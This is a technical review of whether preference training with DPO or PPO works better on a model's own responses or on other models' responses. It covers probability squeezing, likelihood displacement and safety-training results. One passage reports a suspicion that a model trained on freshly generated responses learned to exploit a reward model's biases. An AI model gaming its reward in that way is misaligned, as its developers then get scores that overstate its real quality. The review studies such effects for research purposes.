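A response is on-policy if the model being trained, or a recent copy of it, wrote it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. The source could matter even when quality and label accuracy are the same, because DPO shifts probability between responses, and the model gains little from learning to avoid a response that it would hardly ever write. Good evidence supports this mechanism, but on-policy responses have only a small or mixed advantage in the experiments that keep the annotator fixed. None of these experiments also keeps response quality fixed.

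### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out where the probability goes when training pushes a response down. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next word a raw score. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a training step pushes down the word $r$ with strength $s$, the raw score of $r$ falls by $s(1-p_r)$, where $p_r$ is its probability, and the raw score of every other word $i$ rises by $s\,p_i$. The new probabilities are therefore

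$$p_i' \propto p_i\,e^{s p_i} \quad (i \neq r), \qquad p_r' \propto p_r\,e^{-s(1-p_r)}.$$

The words that were already likely get the largest boost.

For example, a model might have four possible answers to a question, each treated here as a single word. In one training pair, the rejected response is a mistaken answer that the model itself often gives. In another, it is a mistaken answer in the style of a different model.

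| Answer | Before | After rejecting the model's own mistake | After rejecting the other model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken, in the model's own style | 50 | 32 | 56 |
| Correct | 30 | 43 | 28 |
| Correct but vague | 19 | 24 | 16 |
| Mistaken, in another model's style | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

(Probabilities in percent, with $s = 1$.)

Both labels are correct, since both rejected answers are wrong. Training on the on-policy pair makes the model's usual mistake much rarer, and most of the freed probability goes to the correct answer. Training on the off-policy pair nearly eliminates an answer the model gave only 1% of the time, and makes its usual mistake more common. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because training squeezes probability into the answer that was already most likely.

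DPO does nothing at first to soften the push on an unlikely response, because every pair starts with a margin of zero.

The table leaves out the other half of the DPO update, which raises the probability of the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected words compete for the same position, the side effects of the two pushes on all other words cancel. Adding an equally strong upward push on the correct answer raises its probability to 68% with the on-policy rejected answer and to 54% with the off-policy one, so the off-policy pair now helps too, but less. Ren and Sutherland point out that the side effects no longer cancel once the two responses diverge in wording, because the contexts then differ.

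### Squeezing in real models

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probability of the paired responses and of many related texts, such as rephrasings. As off-policy DPO went on, all of them became less likely, including the chosen responses.

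The missing probability had gone to the words that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probability of the most likely next word at each position, and the total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses more slowly, from −130 to −90. A string of the most likely words isn't necessarily a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift could be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

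They then tested whether squeezing makes the trained model worse. The usual pipeline fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses before DPO. Their version also fine-tuned it on the rejected responses, so that these were no longer unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Both pipelines used the same pairs, labels and settings for DPO. They ran both with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had two judges compare the results.

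| Epochs of DPO | Win rate according to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate according to Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

(Win rates in percent of the new pipeline against the usual one, on about 1,000 questions.)

Fine-tuning on the rejected responses made the model slightly worse at first, as expected, but better after DPO. This is the strongest evidence that a response's probability under the model matters in its own right, because neither the quality of the responses nor the accuracy of the labels changed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two judges disagree about it and the researchers tested only one small model on one dataset.

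### When the two responses are too alike

On-policy pairs can cause a different problem. The probability of the chosen responses can fall during preference training, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This can be harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

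In one simple experiment, a model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

The cause lies in how the model represents words. Each word $z$ has a vector $w_z$. If these vectors stay fixed, a training step changes the raw score of $z$ in proportion to

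$$w_z \cdot (w_c - w_r),$$

where $c$ is the chosen word and $r$ the rejected one. Imagine vectors with a single entry that runs from negative to positive meaning: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is 0.5, which points towards "Yes". The score of "Yes" therefore rises by 0.5, while "No" falls by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. "No" has gained on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" has gained on both.

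For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the model's internal representations at every position in the chosen response, and $S_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$S_c \cdot S_r - \lVert S_c \rVert^2,$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. They trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. With the lowest scores, it rose. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

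The next experiment was meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the share of training requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on new requests were similar.

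These pairs were fully on-policy, but training on them lowered refusal rates even though the labels favored refusals. Training on human-labelled pairs from a range of other models caused no such drop, but that comparison changed the annotator as well as the responses. A better test used only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and refusal rates rose. The main problem was therefore the similarity of the two responses in each pair. Their source mattered only because two samples from the same model are often nearly identical.

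*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect, caused by pushing down the probability of the rejected response. The distinction still matters when choosing data. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely under the model, so on-policy responses should reduce it. Likelihood displacement from similar pairs calls for a clearer contrast between the responses, which on-policy sampling alone doesn't provide. Drawing many responses from the model and pairing a good one with a clearly worse one, as Xiao and colleagues did, could address both problems.

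### Early evidence for on-policy data

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared responses from the current model with responses from an earlier version of it. The model wrote a batch of responses, a reward model scored them, and each training update used 64 of them. Every update used responses from the current model when the batch size was 64, but with a batch of 256, the later updates used responses from an earlier version.

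Whether fresh batches helped depended on how much the model had to change its responses. PPO learned faster and better from fresh batches when the reward favoured very short responses, which the model seldom wrote, but batch size hardly mattered when the reward favoured responses of about the usual length. The benefit was larger again when the reward model had learned from a dataset of mostly artificially shortened responses, unlike the model's own. With real prompts, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model also got higher rewards from fresher batches under two other training methods.

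Each comparison used a single reward model, so the annotator did not change along with the responses. But the "off-policy" responses came from a slightly older copy of the same model, and the experiments used methods that keep generating new responses during training rather than DPO on a fixed dataset. The results support the general idea but don't show how much a developer loses by using another model's responses. Some reuse of old responses was harmless, since PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one.

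Other work from 2024 looked at coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the responses the model might write. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues found that neither coverage nor data quality alone convincingly explains why training on newly generated responses beats training on a fixed dataset. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs broader coverage than methods that generate responses during training. This fits the squeezing effect, because a fixed dataset can't show when probability moves to a response it doesn't contain.

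*SimPO*, by Meng and colleagues, helped popularize a simple recipe for on-policy data. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had the model being trained write five new responses to each, and paired the best with the worst, as ranked by a small reward model, PairRM. These rankings replaced GPT-4's original scores. Because both the responses and the annotator changed, a gain over the original dataset can't be credited to the source of the responses alone.

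### Swapping in another model's responses

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy responses in *CROCO*, using the same Skywork reward model to score both. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, on 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. For the on-policy version, EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response scoring closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one, the rule that Xiao and colleagues had found to work well. For the off-policy version, aya-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote all the responses.

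| Responses written by | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| aya-3B | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

(Change in EuroLLM-9B's score on EuroEval, a collection of language and knowledge tests, after DPO on all seven languages together.)

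On-policy data did better than off-policy data in five of the seven languages, with a mean advantage of about 0.2 points. In this comparison, the on-policy gains reached at most 1.2 points. The off-policy gains reached at most 1.7 points and were often close to zero. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless see a sharp contrast between the two, and stress how small the off-policy gains were.

The advantage was clearer in some of the runs that used one language at a time. In Italian, EuroLLM-9B gained 3.6 points from its own responses and lost 0.5 with aya-3B's. But Italian scores were very unstable. Adding the other languages to the training data turned the 3.6-point gain into a 1.3-point loss.

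Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses, rather than their quality, explains the difference. Their experiment can't show this, because aya-3B is also the weaker model. Before training, it scored 3 to 17 points lower than EuroLLM-9B, depending on the language, so its responses were probably worse. Zhang and colleagues also used a much lower sampling temperature for aya-3B (0.1 instead of 0.7), which makes a model's responses less varied, so even the best and worst of its 64 responses to a prompt may have hardly differed. Lower quality and narrower gaps could each explain an advantage of 0.2 points.

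The source of the responses mattered much more for SFT than for DPO. When the researchers fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B on only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, its mean score stayed about the same with its own responses but fell by 6.8 points with those of aya-3B, a weaker model. DPO on pairs from aya-3B did almost no harm. Geng and colleagues found the same contrast between imitation and preference training on weak responses.

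On-policy data may not always be better. When Zhang and colleagues generated new responses throughout training on the Danish data, the score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value, while training on responses written beforehand raised it by about 0.6. They suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases. They also had to reduce the number of responses per prompt from 64 to 16, so the comparison is only suggestive.

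### Fine-tuning on the data before DPO

A developer who wants to keep off-policy pairs can instead train the model to write responses more like those in the data. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, and a preference dataset made for a different family of models. They compared plain DPO, DPO with an added SFT loss, and a two-stage method that fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses before running DPO. The two-stage method reached the lowest loss and most often ranked the chosen response above the rejected one.

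These metrics measure how well the model fits the preference data. The comparison doesn't test the model's answers, so it doesn't show that the two-stage method produced a better model.

It also seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's experiments, in which fine-tuning on the chosen responses for ten epochs before DPO made the squeezing effect stronger than fine-tuning for one. The length of SFT probably explains the apparent conflict. Learning a chosen response at first raises the probability of similar texts, including the rejected response to the same prompt. With more training, the model concentrates on the chosen response and the rejected one becomes less likely again. A short round of SFT can therefore make both responses more likely, while a long one leaves the rejected response unlikely, which is when pushing its probability down further does the most harm. Including the rejected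 responses in SFT avoids the problem, but it briefly teaches the model worse answers.

*P²-DPO* (2026), which also concerns models that process images, measured the mismatch between off-policy data and a model. On its scale, where a strongly negative value means a large mismatch, pairs from a human-feedback dataset averaged −58.5, while two sets of pairs built from the model's own responses averaged 12.4 and 45.6. The mismatch is clear, but the sets also differed in content and labels, so the figures don't show how much of any difference in training results came from the mismatch.

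### On-policy responses still need good labels

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues used only on-policy data and changed only how they selected pairs. Their model wrote 32 responses to each question about diagrams, charts and other images. One method chose pairs by whether the final answer was right. The other used a checklist for each question of the facts and reasoning steps a good response needs. A judge model scored every response against the checklist, and the two responses in a pair had to have clearly different scores.

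The average score on three tests was 81.1 before training. DPO on the pairs chosen by final answer lowered it to 75.8, while the checklist pairs raised it to 82.7. The difference of almost seven points is far larger than the one between sources in *CROCO*, although the models and tests have little in common. A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so labels based on the answer alone may have rewarded mistakes. The two methods also selected different pairs from the same responses, so better labels and better choices of response could both have contributed to the difference.

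### How much of the advantage remains?

Ren and Sutherland's change to SFT gave a clear benefit with the pairs and labels fixed, but the evidence for on-policy responses is weaker when only the annotator is fixed. The difference in *CROCO* was small and may have come from response quality. He et al., also with one annotator, got their best results when the trained model wrote one response in each pair and their worst when it wrote both. This makes sense if a pair needs more than the model's own responses, such as a clear contrast or an answer that the model wouldn't have found by itself, but it is hard to explain if the model's own responses are simply better training data.

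A proper test would build an on-policy and an off-policy dataset from the same prompts and match their pairs. For each prompt, the two chosen responses would have equal scores from the same annotator, as would the two rejected responses, and the responses in one pair would be about as similar to each other as those in the other pair. None of these comparisons matched pairs this way, so the evidence so far supports at most a modest advantage for including some of the model's own responses.

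The question matters because developers often train new models on old preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on five public datasets, including UltraFeedback. Accurate labels on such data stay accurate because the texts they compare don't change, but they can lose their value for training. A rejected response by Alpaca-7B may contain a mistake that a newer model hardly ever makes, and teaching the newer model to avoid it would be like rejecting the 1% answer in the example above.

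Replacing the old responses also means discarding their labels, because each label compares two particular texts. The new pairs need new labels, which are only as accurate as the annotator available. This is a minor problem for chat data, which a strong language model can label cheaply, and Tülu 3 reports better models after remaking both the responses and the labels in UltraFeedback. If the old labels came from doctors or other specialists, however, the accuracy lost by switching to a new annotator could easily outweigh what the model gains from newer responses.

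Before discarding an old dataset, developers can check how much its responses differ from the new model's. One pass through the data gives the probability of each response under the new model. If a response's average probability per word is far below that of the model's own responses, the model is unlikely to write it. Developers could drop the pairs whose rejected responses are least likely, or run a short round of SFT on both responses in each pair before preference training. They could also keep most of the old pairs and add some new ones. Pan and colleagues recommend generating the new responses in one batch before training, because having an annotator judge fresh responses throughout training can cost much more.

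## When do responses from other models work better?

Weak models tend to learn more from other models' responses, while stronger models tend to learn more from their own. Pooling responses from many models can improve the chosen responses and widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected ones. In safety training, though, some ways of combining responses from different models have produced far less safe results than using a model's own responses.

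### One annotator and two sources

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared the two sources in three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and preference training. Zephyr-7B had gone through only SFT, because they used the version from before its DPO stage. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, had gone through neither, so they first fine-tuned it on UltraChat conversations.

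The off-policy data were UltraFeedback's pairs. For the on-policy data, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM labelled both sets. The researchers trained each model with DPO for two rounds and tried every order of the two kinds of data.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
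| On-policy | – | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

(Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.)

In the first round, Llama gained 9.45 points from its own responses and 3.14 from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr gained 5.58 points from its own responses and 12.65 from UltraFeedback's. Phi-2 lost 1.60 points with its own responses and gained 0.16 with UltraFeedback's, but all its results lie within about two points of one another, so the differences may be mostly due to chance.

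Zephyr's final score depended on the order of its training data. It reached 33.28 when it trained first on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses, with the second round adding 12.51 points. Training on the same two kinds of data in the opposite order brought it only to 22.22.

PairRM labeled all the pairs, but UltraFeedback's pairs had already been selected using GPT-4's scores, while each on-policy pair was two samples from one model. UltraFeedback's pairs therefore probably had wider quality gaps and more accurate labels, which could explain part of Zephyr's large first gain.

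Zephyr's answers were also very short at first, averaging 824 characters. The average rose to 1,903 after a round of training on UltraFeedback, but only to 1,278 after a round on its own responses. Asked to fill the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress", the SFT model answered "Red", while the model with the 33.28% win rate offered ten suggestions, many with a full sentence. Zephyr may have partly learned from other models to write longer answers. The length correction limits how much this raises the win rate, but it can't be used to tell what else the model learned.

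### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. During "preference injection", the model has learned little about what the annotator prefers and seldom writes a response that would score well. More of its own responses would mostly be poor, so it needs diverse examples from other sources. During "preference fine-tuning", it already writes fairly good responses and benefits from training on comparisons between high-quality ones. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after one round on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never left the first.

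To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to every prompt, again used PairRM to label the pairs, and trained Zephyr on them.

| Source of the responses | Zephyr's gain, starting from SFT | Zephyr's gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | 12.65 | 3.00 |
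| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.58 | 12.51 |

Llama's responses were better than UltraFeedback's. When GPT-4 Turbo compared a random one of the two Llama responses with UltraFeedback's chosen response, Llama's won 58.8% of the time after length correction. They were also less diverse by the study's measure, which is the average over all pairs of

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x).$$

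This difference stayed close to zero during training on Llama's pairs but changed much more during training on UltraFeedback's. Sun and colleagues conclude that Zephyr needed diversity first and quality later.

The formula compares the two responses in a pair, not the range of styles or approaches in a dataset. It is nearly the quantity that DPO trains the model to increase. A large value may only mean that the model can easily tell the two responses apart. The experiment is therefore better described as a test of contrast against quality. On this reading, Zephyr initially learned more from pairs whose responses were worse but contrasted more clearly, much as Geng and colleagues found for pairs from small models. More accurate labels on UltraFeedback's pairs may also have helped.

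When training started from the SFT model, Zephyr gained almost the same amount from Llama's responses as from its own, although Llama's win rate was three times Zephyr's. After the round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 4 points more from its own responses than from Llama's, even though Llama was still slightly stronger. The annotator and the sampling rule were the same, so this is fairly good evidence for on-policy data. However, the win rates without length correction were 36.9% and 37.0%, so the advantage depends entirely on the correction.

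### Finding the boundary

Sun and colleagues also propose an algorithm for deciding which stage a model is in. It takes the two on-policy and two off-policy responses to a prompt and has PairRM judge all four pairings of an on-policy response with an off-policy one. Over many prompts, it counts the wins on each side, $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$, and computes

$$\text{boundary score} = \frac{V_{\text{on}}}{V_{\text{on}} + V_{\text{off}}}.$$

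Below one half, the model is in the first stage and should train on the outside data. Above one half, it should train on its own responses. (One caption in the study has $V_{\text{off}}$ in the numerator, which contradicts the algorithm and the results.)

The justification starts from an ideal distribution of responses, $\pi_G$, whose probabilities match the annotator's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi_G(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_G(y_1 \mid x) + \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

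If the annotator prefers one response to another three times out of four, the first is three times as likely as the second under $\pi_G$. Sun and colleagues argue that training data should come from the source closest to this ideal distribution. They measure closeness by how often a source's probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the annotator.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for a mixture of 17 models, so the algorithm assumes that each source assigns a higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. When the researchers tested this assumption on the models they trained, it held in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Under this assumption, a source's ranking matches the annotator's exactly when the annotator prefers that source's response, so the boundary score equals the win rate of the model's own responses against the outside ones.

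The algorithm thus measures quality but not diversity, which is supposed to matter in the first stage. In Zephyr's first round, GPT-4 Turbo rated Llama's responses above UltraFeedback's, but UltraFeedback's gave more than twice the gain. A rule that always picked the source with the higher-rated responses would have picked the less useful dataset.

### Does the account predict new cases?

For the three original models, the boundary score correctly identified the more useful data at eight of nine starting points. Llama's scores were between 0.62 and 0.69, and Phi-2's were between 0.23 and 0.25. Zephyr's score rose from 0.40 to 0.66 after a round of training on UltraFeedback, consistent with the change in which data was more useful for it.

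The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses. With a score of 0.58, the algorithm favoured another on-policy round, but UltraFeedback gave the larger gain, 8.52 points against 5.46. Sun and colleagues explain that the on-policy responses were worse, since they won only 46% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, against 58% of those judged by PairRM. The algorithm therefore can't be more reliable than its annotator.

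Two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, test the account on new cases. All six of their scores were below one half, and UltraFeedback did better than on-policy data all six times, although in Pythia's first round this meant only a smaller loss. This was an easy test because both models were very weak, with initial win rates of 5.4% and 1.8%, so anyone who guessed that weak models do better with outside data would have been right each time. A new strong model, or an outside dataset good enough to beat a strong model's own responses, would have been a much harder test.

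The algorithm also worked with SLiC-HF, another loss function for preference pairs, from eight of nine starting points. In the ninth case, Llama had a score of 0.66 after a round on UltraFeedback, but a round on its own responses cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. DPO caused no such collapse, so Sun and colleagues suggest that a difference between the two losses was the cause.

The stages add little to these predictions. Sun and colleagues define a model's stage by which data works better for it, and they acknowledge that the same model can be in different stages with different outside datasets or annotators. A stage therefore describes a combination of model, dataset and annotator. The comparison behind the boundary score is still useful to a developer, because it needs only about 2,000 prompts and takes an estimated 3% of one training epoch.

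### What a mixed pool adds

UltraFeedback's responses come from several outside models, and using several has effects beyond those of using one. Models differ in what they know and the mistakes they make, so the pool may contain a good answer that the trained model would hardly ever write. Drawing on several models also makes the best candidate better and the worst one worse.

For example, suppose one model's answers have an average quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. If it writes four answers to a prompt, the best averages about 7.0 and the worst 5.0. Suppose instead that four models with average qualities of 8, 7, 5 and 4 each write one answer, with the same standard deviation. The overall average is still 6, but the best answer averages 8.2 and the worst 3.8. The gap between best and worst grows from 2.1 to 4.4, so an imperfect annotator would make fewer mistakes.

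In the same example, about 98% of the mixed pairs had a best answer from one of the two stronger models and a worst answer from one of the two weaker models. The risk is that a model in training could fit nearly all the labels by learning to recognize the stronger models' style.

### Thirty models, or ten

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) varied the pool while keeping the annotator fixed. The researchers collected responses to UltraFeedback's prompts from 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. They used a small predictor to estimate each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, then to pick one response that was probably good and one that was probably bad. A language model judge scored these two responses, and the scores determined the label. The researchers built datasets from four versions of the pool and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each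 with DPO.

| Pool | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other three tests | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | +24.0 | +6.9 | +11.2 |
| 15 largest | +5.9 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| 15 smallest | +10.5 | +6.2 | +7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +15.2 | +7.0 | +9.0 |

(Gains in points over the SFT model. The other tests are GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA.)

The 15 largest models, all with at least 27 billion parameters, supplied by far the least useful data. The 15 smallest did much better. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the size of the pool.

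The difference in quality within each pair explains this at least as well as diversity does. The judge gave large, recent models nearly perfect scores on its five-point scale, so two of their responses would often have been almost tied. In the main comparison, which used all 30 models, a rule for selecting two strong responses produced average scores of 4.86 for the chosen response and 4.58 for the rejected one, and a gain of only 2.3 points. Always pairing a response by Qwen3-32B with one by Qwen3-0.6B produced average scores of 4.55 and 2.92 and a gain of 13.7 points, although the data came from just two models and the labels did not depend on the judge.

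Pool size mattered mainly for chat. On AlpacaEval 2, the full pool gave much larger gains than the ten-model pool or the 15 smallest models, but the three gave nearly the same gains on the other benchmarks. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that higher-quality chosen responses mainly help on AlpacaEval 2. Smaller differences between the pools may be due to chance, since the same method with all 30 models gained 12.7 points in the main comparison and 11.2 here.

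Variety of sources mattered more with SimPO and IPO than with DPO. With DPO, random pairs from the 30 models gained only 4.6 points, far less than pairs from the two Qwen models. With SimPO, the random pairs gained 16.6 points and the Qwen pairs 14.5. With IPO, the gains were 12.3 and 9.8. Melikidze and colleagues suspect that SimPO and IPO make a model more likely to overspecialize when all its data come from the same two models.

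### Mixed sources in safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that using several models to make safety data gave worse results. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same kind of SFT. They then trained each with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, varying the source of the responses.

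The safety test consisted of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a rating of 5 counted as a successful attack. A second, cruder measure counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrases.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-chosen response | Trained model's own | 56.5 | 85.7 |
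| GPT-4o's | Trained model's own | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| A larger model's | Trained model's own | 54.8 | 85.0 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same pool | 28.3 | 63.2 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 25.7 | 73.7 |
| Trained model's own best | Trained model's own worst | 14.3 | 54.2 |

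(Averages over the six trained models, in percent. Lower is safer.)

The pairs in the first three rows were labelled by source, with the outside response always chosen, and they led to the least safe models by a wide margin. He and colleagues had found a similar failure outside safety when they always rejected the trained model's own answer. No annotator checked the labels in these three settings, and the study doesn't report how often the chosen response was the safer one. The source of the responses and the accuracy of the labels may therefore both have contributed. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model picks the better response from the same two sources. Results for that variant would help to separate the effects of source and label accuracy, but their table of safety results doesn't include it.

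The comparison between the two mixed pools and the model's own responses is fairer, because a reward model picked the best and worst responses in each case. All six models were safest with their own responses according to GPT-4o's ratings. But the 11-model pool was best for five models and tied for best on the sixth when safety was measured by the presence of refusal phrases. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more informative, since a response can be harmless without a stock refusal. However, each model was tested on only 100 requests, and some of the differences are tiny. For example, Qwen2-7B's attack success rate was 27% with its own responses and 30% with the 11-model pool.

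Wang and colleagues blame superficial differences between the sources. They trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's almost perfectly, while the model's own best and worst responses overlapped. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell nearly to zero within a few steps. Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate.

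Easy separation is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that a model learned only style. A refusal is also easy to tell from a harmful answer, and safety training should teach that difference. Training on the data with human-chosen responses had led to a 51% attack success rate, and the researchers tried to find the superficial feature responsible by removing candidate features from that data. The rate was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses, so none of these features explains the failure.

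The result also appears to conflict with that of Razin and colleagues, whose chat models refused less often after training on pairs of their own responses, most of which were two similar refusals. A possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues' models had only been through SFT, and their best and worst responses probably differed more in safety. Their finding that very hard-to-separate pairs work poorly is consistent with this.

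In this study, average general ability gives little reason to prefer one source of responses over another. Each model's average over five knowledge and reasoning tests varied by at most two points between datasets. Scores on some individual tests changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU after training with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, compared with 39% and 43% after training on its own responses.

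### Choosing a source for a given model

An outside dataset is the better starting point for a model that has only been through SFT and still writes poor or very short answers. The dataset should include responses from weak models as well as strong ones, because responses from excellent models alone provide too little contrast. Zephyr's results also support switching to the model's own responses once they are about as good as the outside ones.

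Preference training for a model that already writes good answers should probably start with the model's own responses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, gives some support for this. Its 8B model scored 80.2 on IFEval after SFT. DPO on a fixed, off-policy dataset left the score at 80.0, while DPO on responses the model wrote during training raised it to 86.1. On Multi-IF, which tests instruction-following over several turns, the score rose 3.2 points with the fixed dataset and 7.4 with the model's own responses. But the two versions used different judges, so better labels could account for part of the on-policy version's advantage.

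The best source of responses also depends on the training goal. For chat, a large pool can be worth using because it supplies higher-quality chosen responses. For safety, the evidence favours the model's own responses, if they include both safe and unsafe ones. A developer who needs outside responses for safety training should have an annotator compare the actual texts, and should check that each source supplies both chosen and rejected responses, so that the label can't be predicted from the source alone.

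## Does the answer change when a reward model is trained first?

When a developer trains a reward model first, the preference pairs affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. The reward model learns from the pairs how to score responses, and the language model, called the policy in this setting, then trains on its own responses. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the responses in the pairs, making them more or less likely.

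One training step changes the policy's raw score for a response $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. (This leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model and treats each response as separately adjustable.) An excellent chosen response in the data affects this step only if it taught the reward model something about the responses the policy writes. A poor response can teach just as much if it contains a mistake the policy often makes.

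Label errors also affect the policy indirectly, through the reward model's scores. A single wrong label shifts those scores slightly, and correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it. But if the errors follow a pattern, the reward model may learn the pattern and apply it when scoring everything the policy writes.

### The same pairs with DPO and PPO

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on five of the datasets from their comparison. For PPO, they trained a reward model on each dataset and had the policy answer that dataset's prompts.

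| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |

(Averages over six categories of benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.)

PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It gained most in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3) but scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Both methods used the same labels, but PPO needs more computation.

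The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of method. The five datasets ranked in the same order under DPO and PPO, and the best scored 6.3 points higher than the worst with each method. Data that worked well for DPO also worked well for a reward model, but the datasets differ in too many ways to show whether the responses or the labels caused the gap.

A pattern in the labels can reach the policy through a reward model's scores, as the Chatbot Arena data illustrates. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Training on their votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The drop was smaller with PPO, possibly because the policy seldom wrote unsafe answers and so was seldom rewarded for them.

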